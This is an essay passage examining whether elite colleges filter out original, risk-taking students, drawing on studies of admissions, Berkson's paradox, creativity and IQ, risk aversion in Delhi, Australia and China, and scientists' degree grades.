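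AI may be making the admissions essay less informative. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), in *Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Creative Diversity*, compared college admissions essays written by people with essays written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They counted how many new ideas each additional essay added to the collection. Human essays added more, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the prompts and the model's settings did not close the gap.

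*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays that several models wrote in answer to the same questions. The models' essays were easy to distinguish from the human ones. Telling a model the applicant's sex, race and home region barely helped, because its essays still resembled other model-written essays more than those by such applicants. The study used essays that models wrote from scratch, while many applicants presumably use AI to revise their own drafts, and newer models may be more varied. If the pattern holds, though, thousands of applicants will submit polished essays that sound alike, and a strange applicant's strange essay will either come as a relief to admissions readers or look like a mistake. Colleges that stop trusting the essay will have to rely more on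 the rest of the file, including teachers' letters, which are biased towards students who are easy to like.

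## How much could such a filter thin out original people?

If admissions officers do mark down applicants who seem arrogant or odd, the number of original people a college would lose depends on how closely their decisions correlate with originality. Nobody has measured that well, but a small model can still show how large the loss would be under different assumptions, and how harsh the filter would have to be before a recruiter should avoid the college.

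Suppose everyone in a population has an admission score and an originality score. The admission score combines everything that makes a college more likely to admit someone, including grades, tests, essays and charm. People who never apply have low admission scores. Suppose also that both scores follow the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes adult height, so about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average and one in 740 is more than three. Let r be the correlation between the two scores, and let the college admit the top 1 percent by admission score.

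A person needs a score at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean to get in, and those admitted average 2.67. If admission score and originality have a correlation of r, each extra standard deviation of score goes with an average of r extra standard deviations of originality. The admitted group's average originality is therefore 2.67 times r standard deviations above the mean.

### If only originality matters

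In a population of one million, about 1,350 people are at least three standard deviations above average in originality. The college admits 10,000 of the million. If r is 0, it ignores originality, and 13 or 14 of the 1,350 get in by chance.

Now let r be 0.2, close to the average correlation between creativity and academic achievement in the studies that Gajda and colleagues combined. The average originality of the admitted group rises by 0.53 standard deviations. About 60 of the very original people get in, so they are 4.4 times as common at the college as in the population. The other 1,290, more than 95 percent of all the very original people, do not get in.

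If r is −0.1, the average falls by 0.27 standard deviations and only about five of the 1,350 get in. Very original people are then 0.38 times as common at the college as in the population.

Such weak correlations matter so much because both groups are far from average. When r is 0.2, people exactly three standard deviations above average in originality have admission scores that average 0.6, and about 3.9 percent of them clear the bar of 2.33. When r is −0.1, their scores average −0.3 and about 0.4 percent clear it.

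A value of −0.1 would already make the filter fairly strong, because the fall of 0.27 standard deviations is larger than the typical personality difference between campuses in Corker's study, which was at most about 0.17. Personality questionnaires don't measure originality, though, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

### If research also needs ability

Few people can do good technical research on originality alone. Suppose it requires ability and originality that are each at least two standard deviations above average, and that the two traits are independent in the population. About 518 people in a million then qualify. Suppose also that ability correlates 0.7 with the admission score. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for a college that relies heavily on grades and tests. A person's admission score is then 0.7 times her ability, plus r times her originality, plus everything else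 that affects the decision.

| r, the correlation of originality with the admission score | Average originality of those admitted | Very original people: how common compared with the population | People both able and original: how common compared with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.53 | 4.4 times | 39 times |
| 0 | 0 | 1 time | 19 times |
| −0.1 | −0.27 | 0.38 times | 11 times |
| −0.2 | −0.53 | 0.12 times | 6 times |
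| −0.3 | −0.80 | 0.03 times | 2.6 times |

When r is −0.1, very original people are heavily underrepresented at the college, but people who are both able and original are still about 11 times as common there as in the population. The college selects so strongly for ability that a moderate penalty on originality can't cancel the gain. The advantage disappears only when r reaches about −0.38. The average admitted student would then be less original than about 85 percent of the population, and nothing in the research on grades, tests or personality suggests that elite students are close to that unoriginal.

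The guess about ability matters less than one might expect. If athletes, alumni children and other special cases weaken the correlation between ability and the admission score to 0.5, the college is still about six times richer in able, original people at r = −0.1, and the advantage disappears at about r = −0.33.

This result depends on comparing the college with the whole population, and few recruiters choose between Harvard and a random sample of the public. A recruiter who can test ability directly, with a hard mathematics problem for example, gains much less from the college's selection. Among people at least two standard deviations above average in ability, those the college admitted at r = −0.1 are only about 0.6 times as likely to be highly original as the group as a whole. The critics' complaint applies strongly to that recruiter, because hiring from the college would give her a smaller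 share of highly original candidates, and she doesn't need its help to find able ones.

### Rich pools and complete ones

The richness of a pool is how common the right people are in it, and its coverage is the share of all such people it contains. Richness is easy to convert to coverage for a college that admits 1 percent of the population. If the college is 11 times as rich in the right people as the population, it contains 11 percent of them, and the other 89 percent are elsewhere.

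A recruiter with one weekend for campus visits should care about richness, since it determines how many suitable people she will meet. Coverage matters more if a field needs a handful of exceptional people, wherever they are. In every row of the table, most of the right people are outside the college, even where the college favours originality. So we can learn very little about Harvard's students from the fact that most original thinkers didn't go there.

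The same confusion can make good predictors look useless. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music and chess. In that evidence, 82 percent of international-level junior athletes never reached that level as adults, and 72 percent of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. Nearly 90 percent of the athletes in the two groups combined belonged to only one of them. The figure was about the same for the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults, and for top secondary students and top university students.

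Early promise could still be a strong predictor despite these figures, because very small groups rarely overlap much, even when being in one makes a person far more likely to be in the other. If two measures correlate at 0.7, which is high by the standards of psychology, only about 27 percent of the people in the top 1 percent on one are also in the top 1 percent on the other. About 85 percent of all the people in the two groups are therefore in just one. But someone in the top 1 percent on the first measure is about 27 times as likely as a random person to be in the top 1 percent on the second.

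### Why professors may see a trade-off

Even if ability and originality are independent in the population, they will not look independent to a professor at the college. If admissions reward both traits, an applicant who is weak in one needs to be strong in the other to get in. Among admitted students, the more original ones will therefore tend to be less able. Selecting people on two traits creates a correlation between them that the population lacks. This is called Berkson's paradox, after a researcher who wrote about it in 1946.

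Test scores can show the same effect. According to Downey (2021), the mathematics and verbal parts of the SAT correlate at about 0.7 among everyone who takes the test. As Downey explains in *Berkson Goes to College*, selection makes the correlation negative at elite colleges, so a student whose verbal score is unusually good for the college probably has a mathematics score below the college's average.

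Huber, Cohen and Staub give an example from basketball in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. Height helps a player, but among 540 players in the National Basketball Association in 2018, they found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or overall contribution to the team. A short player reaches the league only by being exceptional at everything else. A lack of variety in height can't explain the result, because the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches.

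Huber and his co-authors then simulated ten million applicants to a college that weighs several qualities together. When the college used a test that didn't predict performance, admitted students with high scores did worse than those with low scores, because many of the high scorers had got in on the strength of that test. Rejecting only 5 percent of applicants was enough to produce a false correlation. Studies that look only at admitted students could therefore mislead us about whether clever students are less original.

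In the model, if the admission score correlates 0.7 with ability and 0.2 with originality, the two traits have a correlation of −0.17 among admitted students. If the score correlates 0.5 with originality, that correlation is −0.48. Over decades of teaching, a professor at such a college could notice that her cleverest students are rarely her most original, and wrongly conclude that intelligence and originality are negatively correlated in people generally.

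When admissions penalise originality, the effect changes direction. An original applicant then has to be especially able to get in, and at r = −0.1 the correlation between originality and ability among admitted students becomes slightly positive, at about 0.09. A professor at this college sees that her most original students also tend to be among her ablest, because original applicants who were a little less able were rejected. So if a professor has the impression that the clever students are dull and the interesting ones get B's, that is, if anything, a sign that the college rewards originality. The sign is weak because the two traits may also be related in the population.

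Berkson's paradox is also relevant to Deresiewicz's impression that second-tier colleges have more independent-minded students. When a very able student doesn't attend the most selective college, there is usually a reason. If that college penalises originality, originality will sometimes be the reason, so able students who end up elsewhere will be more original than equally able students who got in. The opposite will hold if the college rewards originality. Deresiewicz's impression fits the first case, but money, distance and a dislike of homework also keep able students out, and a student who ignores homework can easily be mistaken for an independent thinker.

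Studies of top performers can have the same problem. Güllich and his co-authors also report that, among the highest-performing adults, the best had tended to do worse when young. Michel Nivard, whose criticism appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), replied that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative relationship among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, likewise argues that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's effect among world-class adults.

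The criticism is a fair warning, but it may not explain the whole result. If early and adult performance are normally distributed, selecting people on adult performance alone weakens a positive correlation between the two but doesn't make it negative. The correlation can turn negative only if early success also helped people get into the group, as it might if former youth champions got more chances as adults. Researchers would have to check whether that happened in each field.

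### Does intelligence stop mattering above a threshold?

According to the threshold hypothesis, more intelligence goes with more creativity only up to a certain level, usually put at an IQ of 120, or 1.33 standard deviations above average. Most students at an elite college are probably above that level. If the hypothesis is right, a college gains no originality by selecting for even higher ability.

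Researchers often credit the threshold hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but he rejected it, as Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*. Guilford thought a high IQ was almost necessary for creativity but did not guarantee it. On a graph of creativity against IQ, people would fill a triangle, with few creative people at low IQs and both creative and uncreative people at high ones. He found many such triangles in his data, but no IQ at which the average relationship between IQ and creativity changed.

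Weiss and her colleagues used three statistical methods to look for a threshold in the relationship between intelligence and creativity. They found none in either of their two groups, 456 young people in Austria and 438 adults, where the correlations were 0.19 and 0.27. But only 47 people in the first group and 43 in the second were above the usual threshold, so their data are weak evidence about the range from which elite colleges choose.

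*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) had many more bright participants. The researchers asked 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, whose average IQ was about 120, for unusual uses of ordinary objects and counted the answers. The slope relating the number of answers to IQ did not change significantly at 120, but it became flatter at about 102. Ten more IQ points went with one more answer below that point and about 0.3 more above it.

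The number of ideas kept rising with IQ, but only slightly. A pupil with an IQ of 140 would be expected to produce about half an idea more than one with an IQ of 120, against an average of 11.6. That difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true relationship may be stronger than the programme's data suggest. If schools referred some pupils because they were bright and others because they were inventive, that selection would have weakened the correlation between the two traits among the pupils referred, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

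Other researchers still defend the hypothesis. *Emotional Intelligence May Be Associated with Some Forms of Creative Potential* says that several studies, including meta-analyses, support it, but that the answer depends heavily on the measures. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, notes that one of the studies that found thresholds for producing ideas found none for real-life creative achievement, which is closer to what a recruiter wants.

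Even a real threshold would give little support to the "excellent sheep" argument. It would mean that students with an IQ of 145 are no more original than those with an IQ of 125. That would push r towards 0 at the top of the IQ range, but not below 0. In the two-trait model, the share of people who are both able and original is still 19 times as high in a college with r = 0 as in the population.

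### One kind of originality, badly measured

The model treats originality as one trait, but people who are original in one field are often not original in another. Bates, in *Creative Achievement*, asked Australian twins about their accomplishments in the arts, in science and invention, and in business, politics and the military. Achievement in the arts correlated at 0.22 with achievement in science and at 0.14 with achievement in business and public life, while the correlation between science and business was 0.29. The twins reported their own achievements, at an average age of about 29, when few scientists have done their best work.

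A college that rewards one kind of originality may therefore select only weakly for another. Suppose admissions readers like inventive essays, so that artistic originality correlates 0.3 with the admission score. If scientific originality is connected to the score only through its correlation of 0.22 with artistic originality, its correlation with the score is about 0.07. The average admitted student would be 0.8 standard deviations above average in artistic originality but less than 0.2 in scientific originality. A penalty would weaken in the same way, so a college could turn away artistically original applicants without losing many scientifically original ones.

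Bates also found that scientific achievement rose slightly with cognitive ability (a correlation of 0.16), while artistic achievement did not. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 112 studies, found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and the ability to come up with many or unusual ideas. The model's assumption that ability and originality are independent is therefore probably a little unfair to elite colleges. If the true figure is 0.25, selection for ability alone would make r about 0.18 (0.7 times 0.25). For r to fall to −0.1, the rest of the process would have to select quite strongly against originality.

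Imprecise tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means a perfectly consistent test. The meta-analysis used typical reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.79, which raise an observed correlation of 0.2 to about 0.25. A penalty of −0.1 also grows, to about −0.13, and the college's advantage in people who are both able and original falls from 11 times to just under 10. This correction doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing.

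### A filter that only catches the extremes

Because the model assumes normal distributions, it could miss the most worrying possibility. Its penalty on originality grows steadily from the least original applicant to the most original. Real admissions officers might be neutral or even favourable towards most original applicants and penalise only the few so unusual that they alarm a teacher or an interviewer.

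Suppose that r is 0, except that the college rejects half of the people it would otherwise have admitted who are at least three standard deviations above average in originality. The average originality of the class would fall by only about 0.002 standard deviations, which is too small a change for any survey of personality or creativity to detect.

The distribution of creativity at the top is also uncertain. In the Hong Kong study, far more students had very high scores for the number, though not the quality, of their ideas than would be expected under a normal distribution. The spread of scores also differed across levels of ability, whereas Weiss and her colleagues found that it was similar. If creativity varies more among very able people, as Guilford's triangles suggest, the most creative people are more concentrated among the very able than the model assumes, and colleges that select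 for ability will have more of them.

Even a filter aimed at people who are both able and original would have to be severe to remove the college's advantage for a recruiter who needs both traits. At r = 0, about 97 of the 518 such people get in. If admissions officers recognised these people and rejected half of those who would otherwise get in, their share of the college would still be more than nine times their share of the population. Officers would have to reject about 19 out of every 20 to remove the advantage.

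## Are students at elite colleges more averse to risk, and does college make them so?

A student who has an original idea still has to decide whether to spend years on it. Deresiewicz thinks fear of failure stops most elite students, and other critics point to the number who go into banking and consulting. These complaints conflate a dislike of gambles, a fear of failure and a taste for prestigious careers, but a person can have one without the others. For example, a student who dreads disappointing her parents may be calm about losing money. Fear of failure probably matters most to a research group, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, and most of the evidence concerns gambles and careers.

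### Gambles for small stakes

Economists usually measure risk aversion by asking people to choose between gambles. Someone who takes a certain $10 over an even chance of $25 or nothing is risk averse, because the gamble is worth $12.50 on average. Elite colleges select strongly for ability, so if able people were more risk averse than others, these colleges would admit more cautious students without meaning to.

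The evidence weakly suggests the opposite. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) offered about 1,000 German adults choices of this kind for real money and gave them two short tests of cognitive ability. People with lower scores were more risk averse. In a working paper with the same title, Falk, Dohmen and colleagues (2008) report that the link remained after they controlled for education, income and difficulty borrowing.

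Later studies disagreed about how strong the link is, and Lilleholt (2019) pooled them in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*. In 97 studies of gambles where people could only gain, with 90,723 participants, the correlation between ability and risk aversion was −.07. Ability therefore accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in risk aversion. Lilleholt found no relationship in gambles where people could either win or lose money, or could only lose it.

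Under the model in the previous section, this would make a college's students only slightly less risk averse than the public. If ability correlates 0.7 with the admission score, the average admitted student is about 1.9 standard deviations above the population average in ability. A correlation of −.07 between ability and risk aversion would then make her about 0.13 standard deviations less risk averse than average. A random student at the college would be less risk averse than a random member of the public about 54 times in 100.

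That figure covers only ability, not the other things colleges select for. Lilleholt excluded studies that used school grades as a measure of ability, so the result doesn't show whether straight-A students are cautious. Good grades also require diligence, and diligent students might be more cautious, which could cancel out a difference this small.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that the correlation could come from mistakes rather than a difference in attitude to risk. Suppose an experiment offers ten choices, and a person who cares only about the average payoff would take the safe option in two of them. Someone who is confused and picks at random will take it in about five, and will look risk averse. If the experimenter changes the amounts so that the safe option has the better average payoff in eight of the ten, the same confused person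 will look fond of risk. Andersson and colleagues varied the choices in this way with a large group of Danes, and produced both negative and positive correlations between ability and risk aversion. Lilleholt looked for features of the experiments that would explain the differences between studies, but found none that did so consistently.

Able people may also be better at recognising a good bet. *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, concludes that they tend to be less risk averse when taking a risk is to their advantage. One explanation that Lilleholt discusses is that they see each small gamble as one of many they will face in a lifetime, over which the wins and losses will roughly even out. A student could take such gambles because they are good at arithmetic, whether or not they are brave.

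Choices between small lotteries are probably weak evidence of whether someone would spend years on an unproven idea. The experimenter states the odds, the result comes within minutes, and nobody thinks less of a participant who loses. In the studies of gains that reported payments, participants earned about $30 on average for the whole experiment. A researcher who starts on a new approach doesn't know the odds, may wait years to find out whether it works, and could end up with nothing to show an employer. Lilleholt left out experiments in which people didn't know the odds, so the pooled result doesn't cover the kind of uncertainty researchers face.

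Lottery choices also predict much of everyday behaviour poorly. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, used lotteries to measure the risk aversion of 658 pupils at four German schools and asked them about their habits. Risk aversion in the lotteries was related to a few things, including a preference for competitive pay, but not to the pupils' health or financial behaviour. Asking pupils how willing they were to take risks predicted more.

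Schneider and Sutter think the survey questions did better partly because they measure what economists call prudence, a preference for facing risks when already well off. Prudent people become less risk averse as they get richer. If many graduates are prudent, a graduate with savings and wealthy parents will be more willing to try something unlikely to succeed than an equally talented classmate in debt, even if the two are equally bold by temperament.

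### Just above and just below the line in Delhi

Even if elite students arrive no more cautious than others, college might make them so. The University of Delhi is a good place to test this. Most of its 79 colleges admit students by their average mark in the exams at the end of school, and each college announces a cutoff for each subject after students have applied. The average cutoff in economics and commerce was about 91 percent in 2011. Students just above and just below a cutoff have almost the same ability, but those below it go to a less selective college.

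*Effects of Peers and Rank on Cognition, Preferences, and Personality* (Dasgupta, Mani and colleagues, 2020) used these cutoffs to estimate the effect of attending a more selective college. In early 2014 the researchers surveyed about 2,000 second- and third-year students of economics and commerce at 15 Delhi colleges. They excluded students admitted by other routes, such as places reserved for disadvantaged castes or for good athletes, and compared those within five percentage points of a cutoff. Qualifying for a more selective college raised the chance of attending it by about 68 percentage points, and the researchers adjusted their estimates because not everyone who qualified attended.

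The colleges share a curriculum, final examinations and a teachers' pay scale, so the main difference at the cutoff was in students' classmates. Students who just got in had classmates whose school marks were about 2.5 percentage points higher on average. They were also among the weakest students at their college, while those who just missed the cutoff were among the strongest at theirs.

To measure risk aversion, the researchers gave each student 150 rupees and let her bet any part of it on a roll of a die, which would either triple the stake or lose it. To measure overconfidence, they asked students to predict how many sums they would solve and divided the prediction by the number they solved. The average student predicted 1.6 times as many as she solved.

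Women who narrowly got into a more selective college put more money into the lottery than women who narrowly missed, by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman to about the 75th percentile. They were also less overconfident, by 0.53 standard deviations, and scored 2.8 percentage points higher in university exams. Men showed no significant change in risk-taking or exam marks, but those who narrowly got in were less extraverted, by 0.48 standard deviations, and less conscientious, by 0.56. Neither sex became more or less willing to compete against another student for higher pay.

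Women who just got into a selective college gambled more than women who just missed. Men who just got in became less dutiful, and they were more likely to say that they skipped class more often than their classmates. These results are nearly the reverse of what the "excellent sheep" argument predicts. If selective colleges turned bright teenagers into careful, dutiful achievers, students who just got in should gamble less and be more conscientious than those who just missed.

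One result fits the critics' argument better. For the most selective group of colleges, Dasgupta and her colleagues found that men who had narrowly gained admission were less open to experience than men who had narrowly missed it. Openness is the trait that critics should care about most. But the researchers warn that they had too few students for such fine comparisons, and the fall in men's openness was not statistically significant in the full sample.

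The lower overconfidence could also discourage original work. A student who sees her own ability accurately may judge ideas better, but fewer people would start ambitious projects if everyone knew the odds. Dasgupta and her colleagues cite research that links overconfidence to starting a business. They think students near the bottom of a strong class learn, sometimes painfully, that they are less exceptional than they had supposed. Deresiewicz thinks elite students fear something close to this, but the researchers did not ask about fear of failure, so the students may have been discouraged or merely better informed.

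These effects are several times the typical difference in personality between American campuses, which is a reason for some doubt. Both findings can be true, because a college that makes its weakest entrants feel inferior may make its strongest ones feel superior, leaving the average unchanged. But the Delhi study measured each personality trait with only two questions, and effects that stand out in a modest sample tend to shrink when researchers repeat the study. It also had no measures of the students' personality or risk-taking from before college, so the comparison depends on the two groups having been alike when they applied, as their family backgrounds suggest they were.

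The Delhi results may not apply directly to Harvard. Delhi admits students by exam, so its students had not spent their teens assembling activities and essays for an admissions committee. Most live with their parents, whereas students at an American elite college live together for four years and share dining halls, clubs and job fairs. The results also describe people at the margin of admission, who are the most likely to find themselves outclassed, and students who get in easily may react differently.

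Harvard students probably feel the same shock of being average, since most were near the top of their school and half must be in the bottom half of their class at Harvard. The Delhi results suggest that this shock can change people, but not always by making them more careful. *Cognitive, Socioemotional and Behavioral Returns to College Quality* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found a larger increase in risk-taking among women from poorer families. If that holds elsewhere, selective colleges may increase risk-taking most among the students who had the most reason to be cautious.

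### Eight years in Australia

The Delhi researchers compared one kind of college with another. In *Do Universities Shape Their Students' Personality?*, Schurer, Kassenboehmer and Leung (2015) examined whether going to university at all changes personality. They used an Australian national survey that had measured the Big Five traits of 560 teenagers in 2005, when they were 15 to 19, and again in 2009 and 2013. By 2013, 185 of them had gone to university.

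The results show a selection effect for conscientiousness but not for curiosity, much as Brooks would expect. About 23 percent of the teenagers in this part of the analysis had a degree by 2013. Among teenagers with the same measured ability and other traits, those who were one standard deviation more conscientious were 5 percentage points more likely to have one. For ability, the difference was 11 points. Openness, which includes curiosity, made almost no difference.

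University had no detectable effect on either trait. Over the eight years the young people became more conscientious by almost half a standard deviation on average, but those who went to university did not gain more than the others. When professors see students grow more responsible during their degree, the change probably comes from getting older. The estimated effect of university on openness was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, which rules out a large loss of openness but not a small one.

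University did seem to affect how sociable people were. Most of the young people became less extraverted as they grew up, but those at university largely did not. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation in the main analysis, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant in a comparison that matched each student with a very similar person who had not gone. Young men from poorer families also became more agreeable at university. They may have become more conformist, or they may have learned to get on with a wider range of people.

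In the same survey, among 11,395 Australians of all ages, people who scored one standard deviation higher on openness were 6 percentage points more likely to have a degree. But in the study, openness at 15 to 19 didn't predict getting a degree, and going to university didn't raise openness. Graduates may become more open after university, perhaps because their jobs and friends encourage curiosity, or the sample of teenagers may have been too small to show the difference.

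None of this tests the effect of an elite college directly. In *Do Universities Shape their Students' Non-Cognitive Skills?* (2015), a later version with 618 adolescents, Schurer and her colleagues report that the effect on extraversion was equally strong across groups of universities and fields of study. That is some evidence against prestigious universities changing personality more than others do, but it concerns extraversion rather than risk aversion.

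### High scorers who don't start companies

People reveal more about their attitude to serious risks when they choose a career, and starting a company is one of the riskier choices a graduate can make. In *Entrepreneurial Reluctance*, Bai, Jia and colleagues (2025) matched records of China's national college entrance exam from 1999 to 2003 with a register of every firm in the country, to see who had founded one by their mid-thirties. The final sample had 1.57 million people, who had founded 150,473 firms by 2015, according to *Startups or the State*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy.

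About 7.4 percent of the graduates had started a firm. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in the examination were about 7 percent less likely to have done so, which would lower the figure to about 6.8 percent. The pattern held across science and engineering, economics and law, and the humanities, and at both the top ten colleges and less selective ones.

When high scorers did start firms, the firms did better. A founder with a score one standard deviation higher had a slightly larger firm, which was 12 percent more likely to invest in other companies and about 39 percent more likely to list on the stock market, although very few firms ever list. So although high scorers in a country that chooses its students by examination may look like conformists at first, they don't seem to make poor entrepreneurs.

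Some of this success might come from selection. Someone with a good job needs an unusually promising idea to make leaving worthwhile, so the high scorers who start firms may be the ones with the best ideas. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Bai and his co-authors tried to correct for this using the number of a student's classmates who came from provinces with a strong tradition of business. That number was a matter of chance, and having more such classmates made a student more likely to start a firm. The correction made little difference to the results.

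The researchers also tested whether high scorers were simply more averse to risk. In one year of a separate survey of graduates, they asked whether respondents would rather have 1,000 yuan for certain or play a lottery for between 0 and 2,000, and whether they thought secure returns mattered more than higher, riskier ones. Neither answer was closely related to examination scores. The questions are crude and, as the German pupils show, a lottery choice may reveal little, but the answers give no sign that high scorers were more risk averse.

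Bai and his colleagues think that the high scorers had better alternatives. Their first jobs paid about 2.6 percent more for each standard deviation of score, and were more likely to come with the right to register as a local resident, which gives a family access to a city's schools and health care. Many of the most attractive jobs were with the state, and 64 percent of graduates in the survey named state-owned enterprises as their first choice of employer.

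The 2022 draft reports differences between industries that are the best evidence for this explanation. In construction, mining and real estate, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 25 to 35 percent less likely to start a firm. In information technology and in scientific and technical services, the gap was under 5 percent. If timidity explained the gap, it should be about as large in software as in mining. The gap was largest where the state invested most, because the state offered good jobs there and perhaps also because private firms had less room to compete.

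In the same draft, graduates of better colleges were more likely to start firms than graduates of weaker ones, even though the higher scorers within each college were less likely to. The college a person attended explained only about 1 percent of the variation in who became a founder, but the direction of the difference doesn't fit the idea that selective colleges turn out the most cautious graduates.

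High scorers did resemble the critics' picture in one way: they were more likely than their classmates to join the Communist Party while at college. They were also more likely to get good grades and win academic prizes. Party membership helps with a career in the state sector, so they may have joined for their careers rather than out of conviction. Either way, joining is a clear case of conformity, because conformity means adopting what one's surroundings reward.

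Founding a firm is only a rough measure of original work. Nearly a third of the firms were in wholesale and retail trade, and opening a shop may require taking a risk but not having a new idea. The pattern may also be specific to China. Bai and his colleagues cite research by Levine and Rubinstein in which Americans with higher scores on an aptitude test were more likely to own incorporated businesses. They also cite a study by Shu, which found that MIT graduates with higher grades were drawn more to science and engineering than to finance. The MIT result is probably more relevant to recruiting technical researchers, and it contradicts the idea that the best students are the most likely to go into finance.

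### Learning what to want

Good alternatives explain why a student might take a safe job, but not why so many students take the same few jobs. For *Career Funneling* (2016), the sociologists Amy Binder, Daniel Davis and Nick Bloom interviewed 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford. Most had arrived at college unsure what career they wanted. They soon learned which jobs counted as prestigious, partly because finance, consulting and technology firms recruited heavily on campus and partly because their classmates competed for those jobs. They came to distinguish high-status work from ordinary work, and many worried about ending up in an ordinary job.

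This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the research on gambles. The students had not planned to go into consulting when they came to college. If their account is accurate, college changed what they wanted through imitation and competition for status, which is a treatment effect but doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more afraid of risk. A student who copies her roommate's goal can still take a considerable risk to reach it, such as working eighteen hours a day for a job that most applicants won't get.

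Interviews with 56 people can show how such a process works, but not how common it is or whether it is stronger at elite colleges than elsewhere. Students at a large public university may copy one another just as much but end up in a wider range of jobs because more kinds of employers recruit there. The Harvard and Stanford students also learned basic facts about jobs. If an eighteen-year-old has never heard of management consulting, finding out that it exists and what it pays is enough to explain her interest.

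### When caution pays

The most serious reply to the critics is that a person with a very good safe option should be more reluctant to gamble, whatever her character. Suppose two graduates have the same idea for a five-year project, and neither minds risk. The project has a 10 percent chance of being worth $2 million to its owner and will otherwise bring in $100,000 over the five years, so it is worth $290,000 on average. A graduate whose best job offer is $40,000 a year would earn $200,000 in that time, so she should try the project. One with an offer of $150,000 a year would earn $750,000, so she should take the job unless the project's chance of success is above about 34 percent.

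The second graduate would still be right to take the job even if she were twice as likely as the first to succeed as an entrepreneur, as someone with more ability might be. Bai and his colleagues explain the Chinese results in roughly this way, arguing that ability raises the returns to entrepreneurship but raises the returns to a good job faster. An observer who saw only the two graduates' decisions would call the first bold and the second a conformist.

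The reply is limited because it values the project only by the money it brings in, while people who do research for its own sake will accept a large pay cut to do it. How large a cut someone will accept depends partly on character, which is what a recruiter wants to know about. The high salary also makes failure less dangerous for a graduate who could still get a well-paid job at 27, after a few wasted years. A rational student might therefore spend two years on a long shot and then go to the bank, provided the bank would still hire her. If employers fill most of their places straight from college, waiting reduces her chances, and the hurry that critics attribute to anxiety may be a sensible response to the hiring calendar.

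Incentives explain the Chinese high scorers better than they explain the students Binder and her colleagues interviewed. Consulting paid well before those students got to college, yet most had not planned to do it. Peer influence and incentives may both affect the same student, who learns from her classmates that a job is desirable and then finds the salary hard to refuse.

For a recruiter, a year at a consultancy is therefore weak evidence that someone is timid. It is stronger evidence when the alternatives were close, such as a research post that paid nearly as much. A graduate who gave up a large salary for an uncertain project has shown something about her priorities, although family money may have made the sacrifice easier. Graduates with no such offer never had the chance to show this. A field that wants more elite graduates to take on projects with a low chance of success could offer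 longer contracts or better pay, but it would then risk attracting people who come mainly for the pay and prestige, as AI safety may now be doing.

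## Do original scientists come from the ranks of top students?

Recruiters care more about whether students will have good ideas in their thirties than about how they answer questionnaires or bet small sums. To find out, some researchers have looked up the old marks of eminent adults, and others have followed gifted teenagers into adulthood. Top students look unpromising in the first kind of study and very promising in the second, largely because the first leaves out everyone who failed to become eminent.

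### Fellows with third-class degrees

Francis Hooton, an ecology research intern at the University of Glasgow, collected the degree classes of nearly 300 experimental scientists who became Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He published the results in The Biologist as *Don't judge a scientist by their degree grade*. Of these scientists, 54 percent had a first, the top class of British degree, 30 percent had a second-class degree or lower, and 10 percent had no degree at all. John Walker, a Nobel laureate, got a third-class degree because he was ill. Hooton concludes that degree grades are an unreliable guide to research ability. He adds that Liam Hudson, a British psychologist, reached similar conclusions in 1960 from a fairly small group of Oxford and Cambridge graduates.

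Hooton's own figures suggest the opposite once we account for how many graduates get firsts. Many distinguished scientists had mediocre degrees, but such degrees are very common. Suppose 10 percent of science graduates got firsts when these Fellows were students, so that 100 of every 1,000 graduates had a first and 900 did not. Among 100 Fellows, 54 have a first and 36 have some other degree or an unclear one. On that assumption, a graduate with a first was about 13 times as likely to become a Fellow as one without. If 20 percent got firsts, the ratio would still be 6.

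Some of that advantage may come from the opportunities a good degree brings. British research councils generally fund PhD students only if they have at least an upper second, as Hooton complains, so a talented student with a third rarely gets the chance to prove herself in research. Existing Fellows also elect the new ones, and they may find it easier to recognise good work from laboratories they know. Hooton had no measure of the Fellows' ability apart from their degrees, so he couldn't separate the effect of ability from the effect of the opportunities their degrees gave them.

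Comparing successful researchers with less successful ones is a fairer test. McClelland (1973), a psychologist who thought employers relied far too much on grades and tests, cites a study by Taylor, Smith and Ghiselin that did this with a group of scientific researchers. The most successful third had an average college grade of 2.73 on a four-point scale, and the least successful third had an average of 2.69. If the researchers' grade averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the correlation between grades and success was about 0.05.

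This is better evidence than Hooton's, but everyone in the group already had a research job. An employer who hires a scientist with a B− average has presumably seen some other strength in him, and this kind of selection can hide a link between grades and talent (Berkson's paradox again). So college grades may be almost useless for choosing among working researchers and still help predict which members of a graduating class would make good ones.

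### Architects and valedictorians

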